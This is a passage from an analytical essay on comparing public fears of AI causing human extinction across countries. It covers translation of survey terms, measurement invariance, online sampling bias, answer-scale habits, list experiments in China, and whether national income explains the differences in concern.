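Nearly everyone in the open-ended survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. Every cause should therefore have scored higher in the open-ended survey, as climate change, pandemics and asteroids did. Nuclear weapons scored lower, though Rethink Priorities put answers that mentioned war but not nuclear weapons in a separate category, and the two categories together reached 75%. About half as many people named AI without a prompt as with one, and it is the only cause whose lower score has no such explanation.

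Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. People may not think of extinction by AI unprompted but find it plausible when a pollster mentions it, or they may think of it but leave it out because it might look silly. The list would partly explain the 17% in the first case, and the 9% would be too low in the second. The survey shows only what people wrote, but interviews in which they explained their answers could distinguish between the two reasons.

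The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, put a similar open question to Americans and Dutch people. According to Rethink Priorities, about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. A four-point gap could easily be chance in samples of ordinary size, and the people sorting the answers may have made different choices in the two languages. Still, an open question is a good way to compare countries, because people name the danger in their own words and there are no answer options to translate. These results give no sign that Americans are unusually quick to think of AI.

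### What people take "AI" to mean

Respondents also need to understand "AI" in the same way, and Gallup has checked whether they do. In late 2025, before adding questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll in more than 140 countries, it tested drafts in cognitive interviews, in which people answer a question and then explain what they took it to mean and how they arrived at their answer. Local interviewers spoke to 48 people in Britain, Colombia, India and South Africa, some of whom used AI and some of whom didn't. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes the results.

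When Gallup asked people what AI meant to them, they generally described chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Gallup then tried a general definition, that AI lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but this confused people more than it helped them. The final version lists common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names particular tools, which differ by country.

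Naming different tools in different countries is probably the right choice for a survey meant to be comparable, because a product that is well known in London may be unknown in Bogotá, and identical words would then give respondents different ideas of AI. But the examples have a drawback for anyone studying fear of catastrophe. A respondent who has just heard that AI writes text and makes pictures will probably find it harder to imagine AI causing human extinction than one who has heard about machines more capable than people. As Lau and Nugroho describe them, Gallup's new questions concern awareness, use and feelings, so this may not affect the World Poll itself, but it would affect an extinction question placed after the same definition.

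The way a survey describes AI can change answers substantially. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from it. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48%. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have made people picture hostile machines. Other factors may also have contributed, since Rethink Priorities offered more answer options, Monmouth had a smaller sample, and ChatGPT was very new in January. But the 39-point difference is larger than any of these other factors would normally produce, and larger than most gaps between countries.

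In Gallup's interviews, many people also refused to choose when asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African business owner called ChatGPT his 15th employee, worried about jobs in his country, and then said, "This thing is gonna kill us". A British participant was calm about himself but worried about young people starting their careers. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes/no items on feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

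A forced choice can hide fear of catastrophe. One South African in Gallup's interviews was hopeful about AI because of his business but also feared being killed by it. If he had chosen "hopeful," the results would not have shown his fear. Pew's question on concern and excitement has a middle option, which lets people like him avoid a false choice but doesn't record what they fear. Gallup interviewed about a dozen people per country to find faults in the questions, so the interviews can't show how common his view is in South Africa.

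Gallup also decided to skip the questions on use and attitudes for people who have never heard of AI. This should remove many empty answers in countries such as India. But results from poorer countries will then describe only people who have heard of AI, who are probably younger and more urban than the rest of the population. Some interviewees who had heard of AI but not used it still gave reasoned answers. Lau and Nugroho want to see how well such people understand the questions in the full poll before drawing conclusions.

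### How translators check their work

Pollsters usually begin with a forward translation, in which a translator puts the original question into the new language. In back translation, another translator who hasn't seen the original translates the result back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions. This catches a missing "not" or a wrong number. It is much worse at catching a literal translation that ordinary people don't understand, because the back translation can still match the original.

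Team review is better at finding such faults. Two or more translators work separately, then meet with a survey specialist and someone who knows the subject to agree on one version. Even a good team can't know how people with little schooling will understand a phrase, so careful pollsters add cognitive interviews in each language. This takes time and money, and a pollster who needs results within a week of a news event is unlikely to do it.

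Corvino and Li couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used *qianyan rengong zhineng* (前沿人工智能), "frontier AI", a more common phrase in Chinese. A back translation would have revealed the difference, but not whether it mattered. In English, "transformative AI" usually means a future technology that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while "frontier AI" means the most advanced systems of the day. A Beijing student in 2024 could have taken "frontier AI" to mean the chatbots she already used, which don't look like a threat to humanity.

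The substitution probably didn't affect the extinction question, though. None of the nine questions that Corvino and Li print in English contains the phrase "transformative AI", and the one on extinction is about "machines with AI". The term may have appeared only in an introduction. Corvino and Li say they framed each question so that people would probably answer the same way in either language, but only a test with people who speak both could confirm this.

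The other term is *qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能), "strong AI", which Zeng and Sun used in 2021. It translates easily into English, but "strong AI" has two meanings in English. Many philosophers use it for a machine that really has a mind, while others use it for a machine that can do whatever people can. Zeng and Sun defined the Chinese term by ability. Corvino and Li describe it as a catch-all for artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence. Without a definition, a reader might have pictured anything from a capable office assistant to a machine far beyond human control.

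Defining the technology as very powerful can also change how people feel about it. GovAI asked its 2,000 Americans whether they supported developing AI and then whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence, AI that can do nearly all paid work as well as people. Average support was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale for high-level machine intelligence, a modest drop from mild support to almost exactly neutral. If the effect were similar in China, the phrase "strong AI" would explain only a small part of the gap between Zeng and Sun's 68% and Corvino and Li's 17%, and the conditional form of the question would matter more.

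### "Rogue", "existential" and "threat"

Ipsos asked about a "rogue AI program" in 34 countries, and "rogue" has no exact equivalent in most of their languages. In Chinese, the "rogue" in "rogue state" is *liumang* (流氓), "hooligan", but writers on AI generally prefer *shikong* (失控), "out of control". Japanese has *bōsō* (暴走) and Korean *pokju* (폭주), which come from the same two Chinese characters and describe anything that runs wild, including a vehicle. A Hindi translator could choose *bekabu* (बेकाबू), "uncontrolled", or *dusht* (दुष्ट), "wicked".

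Translating the English word as "out of control" or as "wicked" would lead to different answers. An out-of-control program might be a faulty trading system, which someone could reasonably expect to cause trouble within a year. A program with bad intentions is much harder to believe in. The English word suggests some malice, so if the Chinese and Hindi versions used words for losing control, that may have raised the very high figures from China and India. The ranking of countries on that question is therefore weak evidence about where people most feared AI in late 2022.

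A literal translation of "existential risk" is clear in Chinese and Hindi but strange in Japanese and Korean. The ordinary Chinese version, *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), literally means "survival risk". The Hindi word *astitva* (अस्तित्व), "existence", is common in phrases about threats to a people or a language. The literal Japanese and Korean adjectives, *jitsuzonteki* (実存的) and *siljonjeok* (실존적), belong to existentialist philosophy, so a Japanese respondent asked about a *jitsuzonteki* risk might think of a crisis of meaning in her life. A better Japanese translation would mention the survival of humanity, *jinrui no sonzoku* (人類の存続).

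"Threat" is also hard to translate consistently. The Chinese *weixie* (威胁), Japanese *kyōi* (脅威) and Korean *wihyeop* (위협) all suggest that somebody or something is menacing you, while the words for "risk" suggest a chance of harm. Hindi speakers commonly use *khatra* (ख़तरा) for danger, threat and often risk. Pollsters therefore can't rely on these nouns to distinguish people who see AI as a hostile power from those who see it as a gamble. Asking whether AI will cause the death of all or nearly all people would be safer, since every language has ordinary words for that.

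### The ATAI scale

Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues published the widely used Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence (ATAI) scale in German, Chinese and English in 2021. It includes a plain statement that AI will destroy humankind. People rate this statement from 0 to 10, along with statements that they fear AI, that they trust it, that it will benefit humankind and that it will cause many job losses. The ratings for fear, destruction and job losses make up a fear score, and those for trust and benefit make up an acceptance score.

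The advantage of several statements is that researchers can test for measurement invariance. The usual model of one person's answer to one statement is

answer = τ + λF + e

where *F* is the person's underlying fear, λ is how closely the answer follows that fear, τ is the answer expected when *F* is zero, and *e* covers everything else. Average fear can be compared between countries only if τ and λ are the same in each. Suppose that "destroy" sounds harsher in Chinese than in German, so that Chinese people give answers half a point lower at the same level of fear. Then τ differs by 0.5, and researchers who ignored this would conclude that the Chinese were calmer. They can detect the difference because the other statements would not have moved in the same way.

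The fear score is a poor measure of fear of extinction because it includes job losses. Two countries could have the same score even if people in only one of them feared destruction, as long as people in the other worried more about jobs. Researchers can instead compare answers to the destruction statement alone, but then they have no similar item to check it against. To compare fear of extinction, they need several differently worded statements about it in each language. Even then, differences between two groups of students may not reflect differences between their countries.

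### "AI" and "robots"

GovAI tested whether its American results could be compared with those of Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Eurobarometer had asked Europeans whether they agreed that AI and robots are technologies that require careful management. GovAI randomly assigned Americans to rate the same statement about "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots". Compared with "AI", average agreement was 0.03 points lower for "AI and robots" and 0.09 points lower for "robots". Differences this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the choice of term had no detectable effect.

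Americans did distinguish between the terms in other ways. In the same survey, GovAI asked each person which of ten applications used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, showing them only one of the four terms. The term changed the answers for nine applications, including driverless cars and Google Search, but not for social robots. So people can picture different machines when they read "AI" and "robots" and still agree that both need careful management.

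About 82% of Americans agreed with the statement, compared with 88% of people in the European Union. But 12% of Americans said they didn't know, compared with 5% of Europeans. Among people who gave an opinion, agreement was about 93% in both places, so the six-point gap came from the difference in how many people gave one. Differences within Europe were larger. Agreement was 96% in the Netherlands and 80% in Hungary, and the share who totally agreed ranged from 75% in Sweden to 38% in Malta.

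GovAI's test of terms such as "robot" is a good design that other pollsters could copy for questions about extinction. But it covered only English, so it can't show that the Greek or Hungarian words for "robot" have as little effect on answers. The statement that AI needs careful management is also so easy to support that almost any wording would get high agreement. Answers to a more divisive statement, such as that AI will destroy humanity, might depend much more on whether people picture a computer program or a walking machine.

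### Which comparisons survive

The most reliable comparisons are between countries where people read the same words. Public First's questions needed no translation in the United States, Britain and most of Canada, and the share of people who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity was similar in all three countries. The share was lower in Germany and Spain, where translation could have affected the answers. "Moderate" is the lowest answer that counts towards the total, and a German translator might choose *mäßig*, which can also mean mediocre, or *mittel*, medium. If the word chosen suggests a smaller risk than "moderate" does, people with the same opinion would choose different answers. This may not explain the whole ten-point gap between Germany and Britain, but it is reason enough not to conclude from these results that Germans are less worried.

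Ipsos asked about a rogue program and GlobeScan asked about AI's dangers. These questions differ even in English, and translating "rogue" adds to the difference, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. The apparent fall in Chinese concern between the two surveys therefore doesn't show that Chinese opinion changed.

Differences in wording alone are unlikely to explain why Beijing students were less likely than American adults to see AI as an extinction risk. Corvino and Li say their extinction question closely follows YouGov's, but YouGov asked about the end of the human race and they asked about a threat to it. A threat is easier to accept, so this difference should have raised the Chinese figure. The neutral option may have lowered it, but even if every neutral student had agreed, the total would have been 36%, below the 44% of Americans who thought extinction likely.

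Corvino and Li's comparison on machine intelligence is much weaker. Half of the students agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, compared with 67% of Americans who told Rethink Priorities it was at least moderately likely. But 17.5% of the students were neutral or uncertain, and many of them would probably choose "moderately likely" if offered it. Counting all of them as agreeing would raise the students' figure to 67.5% and remove the difference.

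When pollsters in the two countries asked similar questions about causes of extinction, the results were alike, even though the students had seemed much calmer than Americans. Misaligned AI came last among the students' causes, and AI came last of five among Rethink Priorities' American adults, behind nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and pandemics. The lists weren't identical, and a ranking doesn't show how likely people think the danger is. But people ranking causes don't have to judge what "worried", "likely" or "moderate" means, so less can go wrong in translation.

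## Samples and the use of answer scales

A well-translated question can still produce a misleading comparison if pollsters reach different kinds of people in two countries, or if people in one country use the answer scale differently. Larger samples don't help with either problem.

### Who online panels miss

Ipsos' yearly survey of attitudes to AI reaches only a small part of India. In its report on the Indian results, Ipsos (2026) says it interviewed 1,000 people online, all from NCCS A, the top band of a scheme that Indian market researchers use to sort households by education and possessions. In the press release *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026), Suresh Ramalingam, who heads Ipsos in India, says the views are those of a higher socio-economic class and lean urban, though the headline refers simply to "Indians".

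In this survey, 82% said they understood what AI is, but a year earlier, only 46% of a national sample that Pew interviewed in person had heard at least a little about it.

The results for Indonesia are even harder to reconcile. In early 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that 43% of Indonesian adults had heard or read nothing at all about AI. Stanford HAI reports that in an online Ipsos survey that spring, more than 80% of Indonesian respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. At most 57% of adults had heard of AI, so the Ipsos figure could describe the whole country only if many people who had never heard of AI expected it to change their lives profoundly.

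An online sample can reverse a ranking of countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online, and found that more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerians in the sample were more urban and better educated than the population, and that data on whole populations show the opposite pattern, with more AI use in richer countries. The researchers reply that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. These controls help less than they seem to, because people without degrees who answer online surveys are probably less typical of people without degrees in Nigeria than in Britain.

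In China, researchers who set quotas to match the country's internet users in 2018 still got a younger and better-educated sample. For its survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) supplemented its own panels with partners' panels and river sampling, which recruits people while they browse the web, for instance through an advertisement. River sampling reaches people who would never join a panel, but only if they are online.

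Online surveys in poorer countries probably overstate enthusiasm for AI because of the people they miss. Pew found that people with less education were generally more concerned than excited, while those online almost constantly were more likely to be excited. It is unclear whether online samples also understate fear of extinction, because in YouGov's American poll of April 2023, frequent users of AI were more concerned about extinction than people who never used it.

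### Telephone calls and home visits

In random digit dialling, a computer generates telephone numbers so that pollsters can reach people who are not on any list. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) used this method in most countries, with about 1,000 interviews in each. In Germany and the United States it also used web panels recruited by probability sampling, partly because fewer people there now agree to telephone interviews. Telephone surveys exclude people without telephones, and people who hang up may differ from those who stay on the line.

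Home visits can reach people who have no telephone or can't read, but they cost more, and other people may be listening. He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, found that respondents gave more extreme answers when a third person was present or there was background noise. So in a crowded household, a visiting interviewer might record more "very serious" answers than a telephone interviewer would from the same people.

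Pew interviewed people at home in ten countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria, and by telephone in thirteen, including Japan and South Korea. Every country in the first group except Israel is poorer than every country in the second. Differences between Indian and South Korean answers could therefore come from national income or the method of interviewing, and the two can't be separated using Pew's results alone. Both methods still reach a much broader public than Ipsos' panel does in India.

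### Agreeing, staying in the middle, going to the ends

People have habits of answering questionnaires that have little to do with the subject. Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Midpoint responding means favouring the middle of the scale, and extreme responding means favouring its ends. Researchers can measure these habits by counting how often a person gives each kind of answer across many unrelated questions.

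The best-known comparison of how East Asians and North Americans use answer scales is *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales among East Asian* by Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995). They gave 5,162 secondary school students, mostly about 17 years old, the same 57 questions about school and daily life, each with a seven-point scale. The table shows how many times the average student chose the middle of the scale or one of its two ends, with standard deviations in brackets.

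| Students | Middle (4) | Ends (1 or 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (Sendai) | 17.0 (7.5) | 13.0 (9.7) |
| Taiwan (Taipei) | 15.0 (6.2) | 12.4 (8.2) |
| Canada (Edmonton, Calgary) | 12.7 (4.9) | 12.9 (7.4) |
| United States (Minneapolis area, Fairfax County) | 11.7 (5.5) | 15.0 (8.0) |

Japanese and American students were only about a quarter of a standard deviation apart in their use of extreme answers, but about 0.86 standard deviations apart in their use of the midpoint. The average Japanese student chose the midpoint on 30% of the questions and the average American on 21%. Chen and colleagues call these differences small, but psychologists would usually call the midpoint difference large.

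Even so, the habits barely changed the comparisons between countries. Chen and colleagues first merged the seven points into three, which removes the distinction between strong and mild answers, and then dropped the middle answers. Differences between the four groups accounted for 20% of the variation in answers (an eta-squared of .20) before these changes, 22% after the first and 20% after the second. Japanese and American students differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions before the changes, 46 after the first and 47 after the second. Canadians and Americans, whose averages were closer together, differed on 27 questions at first but only 16 afterwards.

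Answering habits matter most when countries' results are close, as those of the six Western countries were in Public First's poll. They are a poor explanation for a gap as wide as GlobeScan's, where 40% of young Americans and 13% of young Chinese people called the dangers of AI very serious. Americans in the 1995 study chose the ends of the scale only about 1.2 times as often as the Taiwanese. If young people in mainland China answer roughly as students in Taipei did, extreme responding could account for only a small part of a threefold difference. Neither of Chen and colleagues' changes removes acquiescence, because a student who agrees with everything still counts as agreeing on a three-point scale.

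Che and Lee, in *Examining Midpoint Response Style among Korean Americans*, write that many studies have assumed East Asians tend to choose the midpoint of a scale, but few have demonstrated it. Pew's question about concern and excitement gives the assumption mixed support. The middle answer was most common in South Korea (61%) and Japan (55%), but Germany came third at 53%. Among people who leaned one way, the share who were mainly concerned was 83% in the United States, 64% in Japan, 63% in Germany and 42% in South Korea. Americans were therefore much more worried than South Koreans even with the middle answers excluded, as they were when Ipsos offered no neutral option.

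Other cross-national studies link answering habits to the national characteristics thought to explain fear of AI. In a study of 26 countries, Harzing found that acquiescence and extreme responding vary with collectivism, acceptance of unequal power and discomfort with uncertainty. If a survey finds less worry about AI in collectivist countries, the difference may therefore come from how people there answer questions. A study by He and van de Vijver reports that people in less developed countries use the ends of the scale more and the middle less, even when the questions are about facts. This could have raised the share of "very serious" answers in India, Indonesia and Kenya, although Thailand, which is also much poorer than the United States, had one of the lowest shares.

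Harzing found that people choose the middle of a rating scale more often when the questionnaire is in English, and the ends more often when it is in their own language. If the non-native speakers in AI Impacts' English-language survey also favour the middle when they give percentages, some would raise an estimate of 5% towards 50%, which might explain a little of the higher median among Asian graduates. This is a guess, because Harzing's finding is about rating scales.

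The easiest way to check for acquiescence, a habit of saying yes, is to ask people about opposite statements. In the 2026 survey of affluent Indians, 79% said that AI products made them excited and 63% said the products made them nervous, so at least 42% agreed with both. Most respondents also agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, that companies will protect their data and that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. They may hold all these views, since the statements are compatible. To rule out acquiescence, Ipsos would need to include statements that contradict each other. Japanese respondents tend to have low rates of agreement with both positive and negative statements, so a single statement about danger may make them look calmer than they are.

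### When averages can be compared

Researchers who compare averages use the model described for the ATAI scale, which in words is

observed answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

Acquiescence mainly raises the intercept, the answer expected when the attitude is zero. Midpoint responding mainly lowers the loading, which is how much the answer changes with the attitude, because even people who feel strongly answer close to the middle.

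Errors cancel out in a large sample. If the loading is the same in countries A and B, the gap between their average answers is therefore

(intercept in A − intercept in B) + loading × (attitude in A − attitude in B)

The gap shows a difference in attitude only if the first bracket is zero. Midpoint responding instead pulls the results for both worried and calm countries toward the middle of the scale, but it can't by itself move a country from one side to the other. It therefore can't explain why 64% of the students in Corvino and Li's sample disagreed that AI could threaten humanity.

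Researchers check the model in three steps. Configural invariance means that the same statements group together in each country, which suggests that people have the same kind of attitude in mind. Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal too, so researchers can compare how strongly the attitude is related to age or education in each country. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are also equal, as they must be for researchers to compare averages.

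Suppose people in two countries fear AI equally, but the intercept is half a point higher in the second, perhaps because people there agree more readily. On a five-point scale, the average answers are 3.0 and 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.1 in both countries. A pollster counts everyone above 3.5 as worried, meaning those who answer 4 or 5. If answers follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 0.5/1.1 = 0.45 standard deviations above the first country's average, so 32% of people there count as worried. In the second country the cut-off equals the average, so 50% do. The pollster would report a gap of 18 percentage points between two countries that fear AI equally.

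Smaller shifts would be enough to produce many of the gaps that pollsters have found. With the same standard deviation, an intercept difference of just under 0.3 points would turn 55% into 65%, which is the full gap between the lowest and highest countries on Public First's extinction question. Researchers can't tell whether an intercept difference caused that gap, because Public First asked only one question about extinction, and they would need more than one to separate the intercept from the attitude.

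Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested the four-item AI Attitude Scale on 511 adults in Poland, 230 in Britain and 300 in the United States. All four statements were favourable to AI, and people rated each from 1 to 10.

| Statement | Poland | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
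| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |

The scale passed the configural test, but it passed the metric test only after Talik and colleagues let the loading of the last statement differ between countries. It then failed the scalar test, because forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, by 0.025, and researchers usually accept a fall of no more than 0.01. Talik and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the scale to compare how favourably people in the three countries view AI.

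On average, Americans scored about half a point higher than Poles on three of the statements but 1.3 points higher on the one about using AI in the future, so something other than a general attitude must have affected that answer. Poles were more positive than the British on two statements and less positive on the other two, so which country ranks higher depends on the statement a pollster chooses.

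The statement that failed at the metric step was the only one about humanity. Talik and colleagues suggest that people may have separate attitudes to what AI will do for them and what it will do for everyone. If so, scales that mix the two measure fear of extinction poorly. But part of the failure may simply reflect differences between the samples, since the Polish sample was on average about eight years older than the British one and came from a different kind of online panel.

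A five-item scale of how confident people feel about learning to use AI reached scalar invariance across twelve countries, including Japan, Brazil and South Africa, in surveys of about 20,000 adults. Answers to questions about one's own abilities may be easier to compare across countries than answers about the fate of humanity, which most people have thought about much less. The statement in the ATAI scale that AI will destroy humankind also needs to be tested for scalar invariance.

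### Comparing AI with other risks

When scalar invariance fails or nobody can test it, researchers can compare a person's rating of AI with her ratings of other risks. If she tends to call everything serious, subtracting her average rating of the other risks from her AI rating removes the effect of that habit. Suppose people in the two invented countries also rated climate change, war and pandemics, and these ratings averaged 3.2 in the first country and 3.7 in the second. AI would then be 0.2 points below the other risks in both countries, and the false difference would disappear.

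If people in one country also spread their answers more widely across the scale, researchers can divide each person's result by the standard deviation of that person's answers. Some methodologists object to this kind of adjustment because it can remove real differences along with differences in how people use the scale.

The method can't correct a fault that affects only the AI question, such as a translation of "rogue" that sounds harsher in one language, or make up for people the panel missed. Most importantly, it measures worry about AI only relative to worry about other things. People in a country at war may fear AI as much as people elsewhere but rate it far below the danger of attack. If people in another country are more worried about every risk, subtracting their average would remove that difference. A pollster who wants to know which public expects a catastrophe from AI needs both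 the adjusted and the original figures.

### Unwelcome answers in China

In China, respondents may also give the answer they think the authorities want. Political scientists study this with list experiments. They randomly divide respondents into two groups, giving the first three harmless statements and the second the same three plus a sensitive one, such as one supporting the country's leader. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals a view on any particular one. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 50% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

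In an online survey of about 2,000 Chinese respondents in June 2020, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the estimated share in a list experiment was between 65% and 70%. Agreement that China's system of government is best fell even more, from between 85% and 89% to just over 50%. The differences for trust in government were smaller in a 2018 survey of 1,602 people. Trust in the central government fell from 90% to 77% when researchers used a list, and trust in local government fell from 72% to 67%. Support for abolishing the presidential term limit, a much more delicate matter at the time, fell from 60% to 37% among people who had not given a neutral answer. Most people who had given a neutral answer apparently opposed abolishing it.

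List experiments give rough estimates. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the number of statements they agree with, the margin of error is about 7 points, more than twice that of a direct question. Lists may also not reassure everyone. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have seen respondents count the statements on their fingers, and people online may suspect that the authorities can see their answers.

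Researchers do not appear to have run a list experiment on AI risk in China. The subject is probably less sensitive than the leadership, since most of Zeng and Sun's participants openly called strong AI a risk to human existence, and Chinese regulators discuss losing control of it. If some students in Corvino and Li's survey hid their fear as much as people in 2018 hid distrust of local government, the true share who saw a threat would be about 22% instead of 17%. If they hid it as much as people hid opposition to abolishing the term limit, the share would be about 40%, still below the 44% of Americans who told YouGov that extinction was likely.

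People are more likely to hold back their views when asked who will manage the danger, because saying that AI will escape control may seem to imply that the government will fail. The Chinese figures for trust in the state's ability to regulate AI are therefore harder to interpret than those for fear of AI itself. In the 2018 survey, people with high incomes, who are common on online panels, overstated their trust in both levels of government, while people with low incomes did not. Extinction may also have become a more sensitive subject since September 2026, when Chinese officials accused Anthropic of fearmongering. A list experiment that added a statement about AI destroying humanity to three harmless ones would show whether people now hold back their views on the subject.

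## National income and expected economic gain

Sampling and answering habits can change the order of countries with similar results, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the 34 points between Americans and South Koreans in Pew's 2025 survey. Some national differences in how people see AI are probably real, and pollsters often attribute them to economics.

According to the income explanation, people in poorer or faster-growing countries expect AI to bring them gains, such as better jobs or cheaper medical advice, so they view it favourably overall and therefore pay little attention to the idea that it could end in catastrophe. Any one of these three claims could be false while the others are true, and pollsters have tested the first two far more often than the last.

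The explanation is plausible for some countries. In *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, Cave quotes Edward Lim, who directs a start-up accelerator in Vietnam. Lim thinks most Vietnamese are excited because their labour is still cheap enough to compete with AI agents, while concern is growing in Singapore, which is much richer.

### Jobs, awareness and concern

Poushter and colleagues found that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy (50% each), followed by Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%).

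They also report a correlation of 0.81 between national income (GDP per person) and the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI. A correlation of 1 would mean that the countries lay exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. People in richer countries therefore tend to hear more about AI, but this correlation doesn't show whether they fear it more.

Concern differs little between rich and poorer countries in these data. The median share of respondents who were mainly concerned is 36% in the 16 countries that the World Bank classes as high-income and 31% in the nine it classes as middle-income. The share varies much more within each group, from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy among high-income countries, and from 19% in India to 48% in Brazil among middle-income ones.

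Pew Research Center surveyed 37 countries between February and June 2026. Its report *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares the medians of 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries.

| Answer | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Heard or read nothing about AI | 9% | 28% |
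| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure about jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| More concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |

The figures on jobs support the first link in the chain. Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* reports a correlation of 0.60 between GDP per person and the expectation of fewer jobs, so income accounts for about 36% of the variation between countries. Differences in how many people were unsure explain only a little of the gap between high-income and middle-income countries. Among people who gave an opinion, roughly 71% in high-income countries and 55% in middle-income ones expect fewer jobs.

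People who don't expect AI to destroy jobs may not expect it to create any either. Across the 37 countries, a median of 9% expected more jobs. India's share was much higher, at 21%, but 29% of Indians expected fewer jobs, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries*.

The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the income explanation, because the median share of people who are mainly excited is almost the same in both income groups. If people in poorer countries viewed AI favourably because they expected to gain from it, that share should be higher there. People in middle-income countries are less concerned but not more excited. Some of the difference in concern may come from people who give no answer, since Pew found that in many countries people who know little about AI are less likely to respond.

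Search Engine Journal reports that 76% of South Koreans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, tied with Australians for the highest share, but only 18% were more concerned than excited about AI. At least 58% therefore expected job losses without being more concerned than excited. Singapore is also an exception. Its GDP per person is close to $100,000, but only 46% of its people expected fewer jobs, the same as the median for all 37 countries.

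Slow growth does not consistently go with high concern, which weakens any argument that growth matters more than the level of income. Brazil has grown slowly since its recession in the mid-2010s, which might explain why its people are so concerned. But Nigeria's income per person fell in the second half of that decade, and only 24% of Nigerians were mainly concerned in 2025. Italy and Japan have both grown slowly since the 1990s, and concern was 50% in Italy and 28% in Japan.

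Concern can also change much faster than national income. According to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), the share who were mainly concerned rose within a year by 9 points in Sweden, 8 in Poland and 7 in the Netherlands. None of these countries became much richer in that year, so something else must have caused the rises. Income might still help explain why concern is usually higher in some countries than others.

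### Gallup's 37 countries

In September 2026 Gallup published the first results from the AI questions in its World Poll, which it runs with Microsoft. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine. It also reports that people in Western countries are very worried.

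This seems to contradict Pew, which also surveyed 37 countries in 2026, though not the same ones. In Pew's survey, Israel was the only country where mainly excited people outnumbered mainly concerned ones. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions, since Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, while Gallup asked them to say yes or no to each feeling separately. On average, 72% of Gallup's respondents felt curious, happy or excited and 41% felt worried, sad or angry, so at least 13% had both kinds of feeling.

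Gallup also counted curiosity as a positive emotion. Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*, an Italian article on the results, gives medians of 64% for curiosity, 39% for happiness and 34% for excitement. People can be curious about something that frightens them, as many South Koreans were in Hankook Research's survey. Without curiosity, the lead of positive over negative emotions would be smaller and might disappear in some countries.

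The form of the question matters less for Americans. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys with different wordings and answer options. Negative views are more common than positive ones in all five, though the share with a positive view falls when people can choose a middle answer, to 9% in both Pew's survey and one of Gallup's.

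Gallup calls its main finding about rich countries the "Paradox of the Worried West". Gault (2026) explains in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future. Among people who had heard of AI, 74% of Americans were worried, followed by 67% of the Dutch, 64% of Canadians, 63% of the British, 61% of New Zealanders and 60% of the Irish. These were the six highest shares, and Malta ranked eighth with 57%.

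National income does not explain this ranking well. Singapore and Israel are also rich, but more than two-thirds of people there expected AI to make daily life better. People in some poorer countries were pessimistic too. The share of people who thought AI would help their country was 36% in the United States, slightly lower in Egypt and Bangladesh, and 93% in China. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup suggests that people in Egypt and Palestine live with so much stress and fear that it affects their view of AI, an explanation that has little to do with whether they expect to gain from it.

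English is a main or official language in all seven worried countries except the Netherlands. Gallup's Western results therefore can't separate the effect of income from that of English-language warnings. Gallup also had no results yet for Germany or France, where people are rich but get most of their news in other languages.

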